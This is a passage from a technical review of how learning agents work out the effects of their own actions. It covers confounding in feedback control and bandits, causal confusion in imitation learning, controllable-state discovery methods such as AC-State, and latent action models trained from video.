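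They then tried adding experience of doing nothing. They used a null action for 30% of the steps in the training data, and the success rate was 30%, no better than before. This result is also relevant to Wilkins and Stathis's method, which is trained on the same error as an ordinary forward model. The method can therefore separate a prediction into parts but can't make the total prediction any more accurate.

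Zhang and colleagues therefore train their system, DWM, with an extra output that should contain only the world's effect. The training program keeps the situation the same and swaps in actions from other situations. The loss pushes the extra output to stay the same when only the action changes and to differ when the situation changes. It also discourages overlap between this output and the rest of the prediction. After training, the researchers remove the extra output, and the agent plans with the full prediction as usual.

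| Task | Success without added motion, standard model | Success with added motion, standard model | Success with added motion, DWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into place (the block slides under gravity) | 94% | 32% | 44% |
| Move an arm to a set position (gravity pulls on the arm) | 82% | 60% | 70.7% |
| Steer to a target in a two-room map (a constant drift) | 94% | 60% | 76.7% |

The gains are consistent. When Zhang and colleagues changed the direction of gravity in the block task, DWM still succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 30% for the standard model. But even with DWM, success stayed well below the level without the added motion. Some of the drop may come from the tasks being harder, since even a planner with perfect predictions would have to work against gravity.

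It is also uncertain whether the extra output learned what the world does when the agent does nothing. Zhang and colleagues checked that the output changed little when they varied the action. The gap between its highest and lowest values was 4% to 9% of the full prediction's gap, depending on the task. But an output that had learned Corcoll and colleagues' baseline, the average change over all actions, would pass the same check, because that average doesn't depend on the action either.

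## When an agent's own data mislead it about what it causes

If a captain raises the sail only when there is wind, the ship's log will make the sail look more useful than it is. An agent's record of its own actions can also make an effective action look useless. Suppose an agent stands on a platform that turns 1 degree left or right at random at every step, and the agent senses each turn and immediately turns 1 degree the other way. If w is the platform's turn and a is the agent's, with right as +1 and left as −1, the direction the agent faces changes by a + w. Since a = −w, the change is always 0, so the view never moves and the agent's turns appear to do nothing.

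A forward model trained on this record predicts no change after a left or right turn, so turning appears to do nothing. In fact, each turn changes the agent's direction by 1 degree compared with doing nothing. More data would not help, because every new step would look the same.

The agent can measure the effect of its turns by choosing them with a coin toss for a while. After a right turn, its direction changes by 2 or 0 degrees, depending on the platform, for an average of 1 degree. After a left turn, the average is −1. The coin toss can't depend on the platform's motion, so the platform's turns cancel out in the averages and the agent's effect remains.

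The agent could instead give the platform turn it senses to the model as an input. That isn't enough if the agent compensates every time, because it never finds out what another action would do after the same platform turn. But suppose it turns the wrong way on 10% of steps. Without the platform's turn as an input, a right turn by the agent seems to change the direction by only 0.2 degrees on average. On the steps when the platform turned right, though, the agent's left turns leave the direction unchanged and its right turns change it by 2 degrees. The two actions differ by 2 degrees and so do their results, so each degree the agent turns changes the direction by 1 degree.

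### A good controller hides its own effect

Feedback controllers routinely produce such records. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that holds a quantity y at zero against a smoothly varying disturbance w. As on the platform, y = a + w, where a is the controller's output. The controller senses only y and changes a at the rate −100y. The output's correlation was 0.002 with y, which it directly affects, and −0.999 with w, to which it is connected only through y.

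The correlation is near zero because y is proportional to da/dt, the rate at which a changes. Over a time T, the average of a × da/dt is [a(T)² − a(0)²]/2T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows, as long as a stays within bounds. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that a cause and its effect will correlate unless several influences happen to cancel exactly. Kennaway points out that control systems violate this assumption when they work as intended.

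Engineers face the problem when they want to model a machine that they can't safely run without its controller. Let x be the deviation of a boiler's temperature from its target, and suppose the next deviation is

x′ = px + qa + noise

where p is the share of the deviation that would persist by itself and q is the effect of the heater. If the controller always sets a = −kx, then x′ = (p − qk)x + noise, and the data reveal only the combination p − qk. Suppose p is 1, q is 0.5 and k is 1. The deviation halves at each step, which fits the truth but also fits p = 0.5 and q = 0, a boiler that settles by itself with a heater that does nothing.

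Lecture notes by Pelckmans (2010) give two remedies. The first is to change the controller's setting during the experiment. With k at 0.5, the deviation shrinks to 0.75 of its size at each step, and the equations p − q = 0.5 and p − 0.5q = 0.75 together determine the true values of p and q. The second is to add a random test signal v, so that a = −kx + v. The next deviation, x′, then contains the term qv, and q can be estimated from how x′ varies with v. Rivera shows this on a distillation column. The controller keeps running while a signal that jumps between two values disturbs the set point for the fuel gas, and engineers record how the temperature at the bottom of the column responds.

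Engineers can sometimes measure an action's effect under feedback without a test signal. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions for this when the feedback is linear and free of noise. In the boiler example, a controller that also reacted to the previous deviation would make the test signal unnecessary, because its output would no longer be a fixed multiple of the current deviation.

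### Why a first inclination is evidence

The agent on the platform knew what it was reacting to. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) ask what an agent should do when it doesn't know. They imagine a casino with two slot machines. Without realizing it, players choose a machine according to whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The casino has noticed this pattern, and its machines pay less to players who follow it. The four combinations of these conditions, shown below, are equally likely.

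| Player | Lights | Machine the player is drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. State inspectors must check that the machines pay out at least 30% of the time. They send players to machines at random and find that exactly 30% win. Players who always go against their inclination would win 45% of the time.

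Under both habit and randomisation, the two machines pay equally well on average. A learner that looks for the better machine will therefore never find one. The useful comparison is between the machines for players who are drawn to machine 1, and again for players who are drawn to machine 2. A player drawn to machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and machine 1 pays badly in both cases. The inclination carries this information even though the player knows nothing about the effect of drink or lights. The rule is to choose the action a that maximises

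E[Y_a | inclination i]

where Y_a is the payout that action a would bring. To learn these values, an agent stops just before acting, records what it was about to do, and then picks an action at random.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated this over 1,000 plays. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the inclination won about 150 fewer plays than a player who knew everything, the same shortfall as random play (0.15 wins per play). An algorithm that treated the inclination as one more observation won about 11 fewer, and one that also used existing records of how habitual players fared won about 1 fewer. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses the inclination is never worse than the best one that ignores it. If no hidden factor influences both the inclination and the outcome, the two policies do equally well.

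### When a model sees less than the policy

An artificial agent can have this problem even if its designers record everything its policy receives, because the model it plans with may receive less. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies models that predict the reward for a sequence of actions without predicting what the agent will see along the way, which saves a lot of computation.

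In their example, an agent that goes into a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5 and running away earns 0. An agent that commits to a hug in advance should expect 0.25. But an experienced agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, so in its log the sequence "go to the forest, hug" earned almost 1. If it plans from this log and can also stay at home to earn 0.6, it will choose the forest, where even an agent that looks at the bear before deciding earns only 0.5 on average.

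The remedy is to give the model a variable that comes between what the policy saw and what the agent did, such as the action the policy intended. Suppose the agent takes the unintended action 10% of the time. Its hugs earn 0.85 on average, but hugs it intended earn 1 and hugs it made when it meant to run earn −0.5. Each intention occurs half the time, so the correct value of a hug is the average of the two, 0.25. As with the platform, the method works only if the agent sometimes does something it didn't intend.

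Even an agent that learns by trial and error can be misled by its own routine. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding. For example, a robot that always takes the same route to a charger might learn to turn right after ten steps instead of at the door. Both rules work on that route, and the robot never sees them disagree because it never leaves it. If somebody moves the robot a metre, only the door rule still works.

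### Learning to brake from the brake light

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If a driver keeps braking for 50 video frames, the light is already on in all but the first. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking. An otherwise identical policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in the road, and it drives well.

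The light is reafference, but the policy treats it as information about the road. De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, though it is usually called causal confusion. Ordinary testing on recordings doesn't catch it, because in the recordings the light predicts the driver's actions well. De Haan and colleagues report an earlier comparison of two policies in a realistic driving simulator. The policy that received the car's past positions matched held-out recordings better than the one that did not. But when the two policies drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

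To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any subset of them. They then let the network act on different subsets to see which earn the most reward, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. In simulations of a car on a hill and a hopping robot, they needed tens of trial runs. On three Atari games with the previous action shown as a number on the screen, trial runs also helped, but asking the expert did not.

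### Mistaking a choice for a clue

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a related error that arises when a model learns to predict an expert and then acts on its own predictions. Suppose one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model that watches the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It treats this choice as if the expert had made it, and so becomes certain that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half.

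The agent should use P(θ|do(a)) here instead of P(θ|a), the probability of each arrangement given the choice. P(θ|do(a)) equals P(θ), because a choice made without knowing the arrangement is no evidence about it. What happens after the choice is still evidence. Ortega and colleagues compare treating a choice this way to the nervous system's use of the efference copy.

The error can reinforce itself when the model chooses repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model tries machine 3 and loses, the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%, because a loss is three times as likely if it is not the best. But if the model counts its own choice as an expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because an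 expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best, which outweighs the loss. In one simulated run, the model played a wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won 5 times. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with this error, and on the best one in all three runs where it treated its choices as interventions.

A language model makes the same error if it treats its own words as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. In its training text, people who wrote such sentences had usually seen the menu, so the assistant believes its guess once it has made it. The error shrinks when the conversation already contains enough information to answer the question.

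### Do larger models or interactive training help?

Ortega and colleagues argue that a larger model or more recordings would not remove the error, because the recordings never show what an expert would do after a choice made without the hidden facts. They propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows those facts reveals, at each step, what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the history contains the model's own actions. They considered it an open problem to learn this from recordings alone.

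Later experiments with language models fit the prediction that scale alone is not enough, although they don't isolate the cause. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to answer again after advice from a fictional second model. Google's small Gemma 3 12B model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. Larger models such as GPT-4o showed the same bias. The first answer contained no information the model didn't already have, so this result is what we would expect if models treat their own output as evidence. However, a model that had only learned to be consistent would behave the same way.

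Robot policies built on large pretrained models still suffer from causal confusion. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave such a policy unchanged and train a small network to correct its actions, using data from moments when a human operator takes over. The target for each correction is the operator's action minus the robot's planned action. If the small network receives the planned action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and replace it with its own guess at the operator's action. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction then becomes the same problem as learning the whole task from scratch, however much data there is.

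The proof shows that the large policy drops out, but it doesn't show that performance must suffer, since with enough takeovers the small network might learn the task by itself. With a realistic amount of data, performance did suffer in a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target. The original policy succeeded 57.5% of the time, and adding corrections from a network that received the planned action lowered this to 40%. When the network received only the size of the planned movement, success rose to 95%.

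Withholding the misleading input works only if the same information isn't available from another input. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command instead of learning to fly. When the engineers withheld the command, the policy copied the measured velocity, which was largely a result of the command. The choice of pretrained model can also matter. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that robot policies trained on the same data but built on different models varied widely in how much they relied on misleading visual cues. Those cues come from the scene, not the robot's own actions, so the finding is only indirect evidence about agents misled by their own data.

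Interactive training addresses the cause by collecting new data. If the braking policy drives and an expert labels what it should have done, the data will include pedestrians in the road with the brake light off and the label "brake", so the light will no longer reliably predict the label. But the method needs a lot of an expert's time. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger, the standard version, needed hundreds of expert answers to match their own method on the car task, and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. The results also depend on how the system uses the corrections. Guo and colleagues gave a robot two hours of human corrections on plugging connectors into sockets. Retraining the whole policy on them raised its success rate from 10% to 20%, while training the small correction network raised it to 53.3%.

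### What each kind of data can settle

| Data | What an agent can learn from them | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of somebody else | What tends to follow each action when that person chooses it | What the action causes, unless the recordings include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome |
| The agent's own log, including what its policy acted on | The effect of each action in situations where it tried several | The effects of actions it never took there |
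| Randomised actions | The average effect of each action | Whether the effect differs with a hidden factor |
| Actions randomised after recording the inclination | The average effect for each inclination | What another action would have done on one particular occasion |

(If a video has no record of the actions, even which action somebody took is uncertain.) The casino experiment measures a counterfactual: what players drawn to one machine would have won on the other. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual realizable if some physical procedure can produce samples of it. This one is realizable because players are drawn to a machine before they act, so an experimenter can record that inclination and then change the action.

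Randomising reduces an agent's performance at every step. In the casino, 100 random plays win about 15 fewer times than 100 plays against the inclination. In the boiler, a smaller test signal disturbs the temperature less but takes longer to reveal the heater's effect. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the test signal has standard deviation s, and the experiment lasts n steps, the error in the estimate of q is typically about σ/(s√n). With σ at 1 degree, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 400 steps if s is 0.5, and 10,000 steps if s is 0.1.

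Some experiments are too dangerous to run even briefly. A driving agent can't steer at random in front of a lorry to learn what would happen, and de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human expert in that position to answer the question either. An agent can randomise its actions where mistakes do little harm, such as on an empty road or in a simulator, but then it has to assume that those actions have the same effects in traffic.

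## Finding the part of the world the agent controls

Randomising an action shows its effect in the situation where the agent tried it. An agent that will act in the same world for a long time can avoid much of this experimentation by learning which parts of the world respond to its actions at all. For example, a driver who knows that steering doesn't affect the clouds doesn't need to test whether it does.

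### Locating the player on the screen

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, call a pixel contingent if its next colour depends on the agent's current action. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the contingent region surrounds the chicken and leaves out the cars. This definition again depends on whether some other action would have changed the outcome, so it suits a search for everything the agent could affect.

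The game simulator can save and restore a game, so Bellemare and colleagues could try different actions from the same moment and record which pixels differed. They trained a simple classifier on these records to predict whether a patch of the screen is contingent from the colours around it. A program then estimated the player's position from the contingent region and added it to the description of the screen given to a learning agent. They developed the method on five games and tested it on 46 others. Adding the position to one standard description improved the score significantly in 17 games and lowered it in 7. With another description, it helped in 22 and hurt in 6.

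In a second version, the agent could not save and restore the game. It learned to predict which pixels would change colour after each action, and counted a pixel as contingent on its actions if the predictions for two actions differed by more than a threshold. The best threshold was 0.1 in Space Invaders and 10 in Beam Rider. With a compromise value of 4, the agent often lost track of the player.

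Both versions assume that the contingent region shows where the player is. In a first-person game, turning changes nearly every pixel, so the region covers most of the screen. The agent is controlling its viewpoint, but the region would look the same if it were controlling the scenery.

An inverse model, which infers the action from the observations before and after it, can find the player without a simulator. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes such a model, which divides the screen into a grid. For each cell, a neural network scores how well the change there fits each possible action. The network also gives each cell a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It predicts the action from the weighted sum of the scores. In the game Freeway, cars move the same way whatever the player does, so they don't help the prediction, and training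 shifts the weight to the chicken the player controls. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player in mid-jump can't change course, so actions taken then leave no evidence on the screen. Choi and colleagues added a term to the training loss that spreads the weights out when no cell helps.

The agent used its learned location to explore. It earned a bonus of 1/√n on its n-th visit to a place, so the hundredth visit earned a tenth as much as the first. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, the average score rose from 13 to 6,635. A version that read its location from the game's memory scored 6,600, so the learned location worked about as well there. In Private Eye, the agent scored 5,316 with the learned location and 24,296 with the location from memory.

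### Splitting the state in two

A player's position is only one kind of thing an agent can control. The general approach divides the whole state of the environment into an endogenous part, s, which the agent's actions can change, and an exogenous part, e, which evolves regardless of them. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, write the probability of the next state as a product:

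T(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × T(e′ | e)

The action a appears only in the first factor, and each factor involves only one part of the state. The agent sees only an observation x, such as a camera image, that mixes s and e, so it has to learn an encoder f that extracts s from x.

Lamb and colleagues compare s to a video game's engine and e to its graphics. The 2019 remake of the 1993 game Link's Awakening plays much like the original, but the file grew from 8 megabytes to 5.8 gigabytes. The part that responds to a player can be a tiny fraction of what the player sees. One of their test worlds shows nine mazes, each with its own player and 68 positions. The nine players together have 68⁹, or about 3 × 10¹⁶, possible arrangements, but an agent that moves only one player needs to distinguish just 68.

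One way to learn a compact description of images is to train a network to compress and reconstruct each image, or to predict the next one. Such a network has to describe everything that changes. On a divided highway, it would encode every arrangement of cars on the far side of the barrier, although those cars can never reach the agent. If its capacity is limited, it keeps whatever information reduces the pixel error most, which may not include the agent.

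Over six hours, Lamb and colleagues recorded about 14,000 images of a real robot arm moving among nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and nodding toy birds. They trained one network to reconstruct the image and another to predict the next image, then tried to read the arm's position from what each network had learned. They got the position right 21% of the time with either network, compared with 11% for random guessing.

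### Predicting actions instead of pixels

An inverse model avoids the television because the programme on the screen is no help in working out which way the arm moved. But a model that looks only one step ahead can give the same label to states that differ. Suppose an agent lives in a ring of six rooms, numbered 1 to 6, and can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay. Suppose the encoder labels rooms 1 and 4 as A, rooms 2 and 5 as B, and rooms 3 and 6 as C. A clockwise step always leads from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, an anticlockwise step does the reverse, and staying keeps the label. Two consecutive labels therefore reveal the action perfectly. The encoder makes no errors, although it confuses every room with the one opposite. (Lamb and colleagues use the same ring without the option of staying.)

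Their method, AC-State, compares observations further apart. It takes an observation x_t and another from k steps later, with k varying at random, and predicts the first action the agent took in between. The loss for each pair is

−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)

Suppose the agent starts in room 1 of the ring and takes two steps. If it ends in room 3, its first action must have been to move clockwise. If it ends in room 6, its first action must have been to move anticlockwise or stay. An encoder that labels rooms 3 and 6 both as C loses this information, so training pushes it to give them different labels.

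Minimizing the loss doesn't by itself make the encoder discard the television, because an encoder that kept the whole image would predict the action just as well. Lamb and colleagues therefore look for the encoder with the fewest labels among those with the lowest loss, and approximate this by limiting how much information the encoder can pass on. They also require that the agent's choices don't depend on e, a condition that random actions satisfy. If the arm tended to move left whenever the television showed a football match, the match would help predict the action and the encoder would keep it.

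A probe identified the robot arm's position correctly 99.83% of the time from AC-State's labels, compared with 86.75% for a one-step inverse model. The one-step model had merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicted.

The agent can also use the labels as a map for planning. In a version of the nine mazes, a third of the actions sent the player back to its starting point, so a player acting at random would go ten steps without being sent back less than 2% of the time. Random exploration reached no more than a quarter of the 68 positions in 25,000 steps. An agent that used its AC-State map to plan routes to rarely visited positions reached all of them.

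A multi-step inverse model can learn about objects the agent moves as well as about the agent itself. *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a grid world where the agent could push or pull a block that had no effect on the agent. The learned description included the positions of both the agent and the block. Suppose the agent stands just to the left of the block and is back in the same place two steps later. If it went right and then left, it pushed the block, but if it went left and then right, the block hasn't moved. You can therefore tell the first action only from the block's position. A one-step model can ignore the block because the agent's own movement is enough to identify the action.

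Islam and colleagues point out another problem. If the screen shows the agent's last action, a one-step model can predict that action by reading it off the screen, without learning anything else. A longer gap between the two screens prevents this unless the screen shows the whole recent history of actions. With the longer gap, the last action shown on the second screen is later than the one the model has to predict.

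### A route that the method cannot map

Lamb and colleagues' proof that AC-State finds the correct s assumes that the set of endogenous states is finite, that each action has a definite result in each state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps, which rules out irreversible damage. They concluded that looking D steps ahead is enough under these assumptions. However, *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows that in some worlds the number of steps needed grows with the square of D, and in others no number is enough.

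One of their examples works like a tram line. A tram leaves its depot on a left or right loop, each with two stops, and returns to the depot on the third step. The driver's choice matters only at the depot. Suppose the model is given an observation of the tram at the depot and another, k steps later, at a stop on the left loop. The tram is at the first stop if k is 1 and at the second if k is 2. In both cases the driver first chose left, so the encoder can give both stops the same label without increasing the loss. A larger k doesn't help, because once the tram returns to the depot, the driver chooses again and the tram's position no longer depends on the earlier choice.

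The encoder with the fewest labels therefore has only three, for the depot, the left loop and the right loop. These labels are no use for planning. From "left loop", the next step seems to lead to the depot half the time and to stay on the left loop the other half, although the real tram moves deterministically. This happens because the line is periodic, with the tram at the depot only on every third step. No starting point leads to both stops on a loop in the same number of steps, so k alone always distinguishes them and the encoder doesn't have to give them different labels.

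Levine and colleagues fix this by adding a second loss, the error of a forward model that predicts the next label from the current label and the action. With three labels, the prediction is a guess on two of every three steps. The loss is log 2 on each of those steps, or 0.46 per step on average. With separate labels for the stops, the loss is zero. The inverse loss is still needed, because without it an encoder could give everything the same label and make the next label perfectly predictable.

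The ring of rooms shows that some merging is harmless. If the agent cannot stay in place, every step moves it between an odd-numbered room and an even-numbered one, so the ring is periodic too. Even the combined loss then merges opposite rooms. This is correct because the agent controls only which pair of opposite rooms it is in. The room number alternates between odd and even whatever the agent does, so its parity is exogenous.

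In tests with images of the nine mazes, both methods learned a usable map in all 20 training runs. When Levine and colleagues made the mazes periodic, AC-State succeeded in 1 run out of 20 and their method in 19. They describe the failures as edge cases, because AC-State works with D steps if there is even one state where the agent can stay put. But they note that many real agents can't stay in one place forever, and the forward loss also helped in some worlds that were not periodic.

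### Control that comes and goes

A cup on a table belongs to s, because a robot arm can move it. But for most of the time the arm is too far away to affect it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure whether an agent can influence an object in the situation it is in now. If S′ is the object's next position, their measure in state s is

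C(s) = average over actions a of D[ P(S′ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ | s) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and P(S′ | s) is the mixture of outcomes over random actions. If every action leads to the same distribution, C is zero.

Suppose the arm has four equally likely actions and only one would move the cup. Averaged over the actions, the cup moves with probability 1/4. The action that moves it contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and each of the others contributes log₂ (4/3), or 0.415 bits, so C, the average, is 0.81 bits. C is zero when the arm's action makes no difference to the cup, such as when the arm is out of reach, the table rotates and carries the cup along, or something jostles the cup at random.

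Seitzer and colleagues trained a network to predict the object's next position and compared its predictions for 64 random actions. In a simulated task where an arm picks up and places an object, they tested how well C separated the states where the arm had influence from those where it did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, C scored 0.97. The unpredictability of the object's movement scored 0.84, since it also reflects changes the agent doesn't cause. The simulator's record of whether the arm was touching the object scored 0.79, probably because the arm can influence an object it isn't touching yet but will touch during the next step.

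Like the test for contingent pixels, C describes the situation rather than the action taken, so it is as high when the arm moves away from the cup as when it knocks the cup over. Seitzer and colleagues accept this because not every agent has a null action to compare with.

An agent can also use the measure to decide what to practise. With C as its only reward, a simulated arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air. When C was added to the task's own reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster. In another set of tasks, an agent that learned more often from past episodes in which it had influence reached the same success rate 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with a standard way of choosing episodes. One of these tasks had a rotating table, where an agent that looked for any movement of the object would have studied movement caused by the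 table.

Seitzer and colleagues' method requires specifying in advance which numbers describe which object, and it assumes that the agent observes the complete state. AC-State can start from camera images, but it produces one label for everything the agent can affect and doesn't indicate what the agent can affect at a given moment. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), which reuses Seitzer and colleagues' measure, notes that the network only has to predict one step ahead, so its errors don't build up.

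### Video with no recorded actions

AC-State and Seitzer and colleagues' measure both need a record of the agent's actions. The internet has vast amounts of video of people handling objects, but no record of their muscle commands. Latent action models try to infer something like an action from the video. An inverse network receives two consecutive frames, o and o′, and produces a short code z, the latent action. A forward network receives only o and z and predicts o′. The two networks are trained together to make this prediction as close as possible to the real frame. Engineers can then train a policy to choose z from observations, and use a few recordings with real actions to translate z into motor commands.

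If nothing moves but the agent, its action is usually the shortest description of what changed. With a busy background, the code has other things to describe. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, split the change between frames into two parts. Let h(s, e) be the image that the agent's state s and the background e produce together. Then

o′ − o = [h(s′, e) − h(s, e)] + [h(s′, e′) − h(s′, e)]

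The first bracket is the change due to the agent, with the background held still, and the second is the change due to the background. The forward network is not given the new background e′, so any information about it has to come through z, and including it there lowers the error. For networks that only multiply their inputs by constants and add the results, Lee and colleagues prove that the best possible z always depends on e′, provided the background varies in every direction that the image can.

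Suppose, for example, that the agent's action changes one pixel by +1 or −1, the background changes another by +3 or −3, and the latent action z is a single number. The remaining squared error is 9 if z encodes the action but 1 if it encodes the background, so training favours a z that contains no information about the action.

Lee and colleagues also tested a nonlinear model called LAPA, using pairs of robot videos that showed the same movements, with a different robot edited into one video of each pair. They gave the inverse network the original current frame and the edited next frame, then gave the forward network the original current frame and the resulting z. The prediction resembled the edited frame. If z had contained only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot after the movement.

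Prediction accuracy is given in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. The prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than the model's normal reconstruction when both were compared with the original next frame, or about 5.4 times the squared error. When the edited frame was used instead, the prediction was only 1.9 decibels worse than the reconstruction. The model also reconstructed edited videos 1.4 decibels worse than original ones, but that is too small a difference for unfamiliar images to explain the 7.3-decibel drop. The test is more extreme than normal use, since a robot never turns into another robot between two frames of an ordinary video. It shows that z can carry the appearance of the next frame, but not how much of z is taken up this way in normal use.

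### Telling the model what to ignore

Training with some recorded actions helps. If z also has to predict the recorded action, and the action doesn't depend on the background, then z has to become more consistent across backgrounds. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for any target that the background hardly affects. Such targets include optical flow, the measured motion of each pixel, though a moving background also produces flow. Another remedy uses two recordings of the same movement against different backgrounds. The model infers z from one and has to use it to predict the next frame of the other, so information about the first background doesn't help.

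The choice of visual features also affects the size of the disturbance. Lee and colleagues show that its average size equals how often the background changes multiplied by how much each change alters the input. An engineer can't stop the background from changing, but can choose an input that those changes affect less. Features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on many images, respond more to objects and less to background detail than raw pixels do. In Lee and colleagues' examples, a model using these features attended more to the objects a robot was handling.

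Segmentation removes the background from the training target. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing program to mark which pixels belong to the agent and counts prediction errors only on those pixels. The model still receives the whole image, but putting the background into z does not reduce the errors that count. The paper tests this on simulated bodies that had to run, hop or walk in front of moving videos, with a shifting camera and changing colours.

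| Training of the latent actions | Error in reading the true action from z | Score as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Video only, errors counted everywhere | 0.51 | 8% |
| Video and 128,000 recorded actions | 0.22 | 57% |
| Video, errors counted on the agent's pixels (exact masks from the simulator) | 0.21 | 38% |
| Video, errors counted on the agent's pixels (masks from the segmentation program) | 0.23 | 36% |

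The masks made z about as informative as the recorded actions did, but the resulting policies still performed worse. On a set of tasks with a robot arm and objects, however, the policy trained with exact masks achieved 84% of the expert's success rate, compared with 78% for the one trained with recorded actions and 64% for the one trained on video alone.

Masks have two drawbacks. First, if the arm pushes a cup, the cup lies outside the mask, so training doesn't reward z for explaining how the cup moved. Fechner and colleagues leave the cup visible as an input for this reason, but only the arm's pixels shape the code. Second, somebody has to draw a box around the agent in the first frame, because the program follows the agent but doesn't discover which thing in the video is the agent.

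### What video alone cannot settle

Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, argue that this kind of outside help is unavoidable. An action changes the physical world, which changes the image, and neither step is reversible in general. A hand moving left in front of a plain wall can look the same as a still hand filmed by a camera moving right. Even if the physical change is known, a branch may have moved because somebody pushed it or because the wind blew. Different combinations of actions and outside events can therefore produce the same video, and no amount of such video is enough to tell them apart.

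In the nine mazes, AC-State could find the one player it controlled because it had a record of that player's actions. A video without that record would show nine players moving through similar mazes, and nothing in it would identify the agent.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model trained on video alone should aim to describe all the changes in a scene in a form that makes the action easy to find later. Their model first learns a vocabulary of small local movements, such as shifts, rotations and background drift, and combines them into the code z. A decoder then uses 32 recordings that include the real actions to learn which of these changes the agent caused. The vocabulary transferred fairly well to a body with a different shape, where its error was 49% higher than on the training body. The error of a single undivided code rose by 65%.

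This is consistent with the successes of masks and labels, because each of those methods adds information that the video lacks. Recorded actions show what the agent did, a mask shows which thing is the agent, and paired recordings show which changes belong to the background.

### Can the two parts stay separate?

Lamb and colleagues define the exogenous part as whatever can never interact with the agent. Von Holst's branch in the wind does not meet this condition, because its next position depends on both the push and the wind and so can't follow T(s′ | s, a) alone. The turning platform and the drifting boat don't meet it either. In Islam and colleagues' example of a robot in a busy street, the birds overhead meet the condition, but the people crossing the robot's route do not.

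A looser model lets the exogenous part affect the endogenous part but not the reverse:

T(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a, e) × T(e′ | e)

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) uses the example of a shop whose stock depends on customer demand. If the shop has 10 units, orders 5 more and sells 7, it has 8 left. If it sells 2, it has 13. The starting stock and the order are the same in both cases, so demand caused the difference. The shop doesn't control demand but has to consider it to manage its stock, so an agent that plans has to keep this kind of exogenous information.

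AC-State has no guarantee in such a world, though it may still do something sensible. Suppose the agent can see the wind moving a flag. Knowing the wind helps determine whether the agent pushed the branch, so the inverse loss favors an encoder that keeps information about the flag. But the wind changes at random, which violates the condition that each action has a definite result in each state. Lamb and colleagues didn't test this case, because in their experiments the television never moved the robot arm and the other eight players were in separate mazes.

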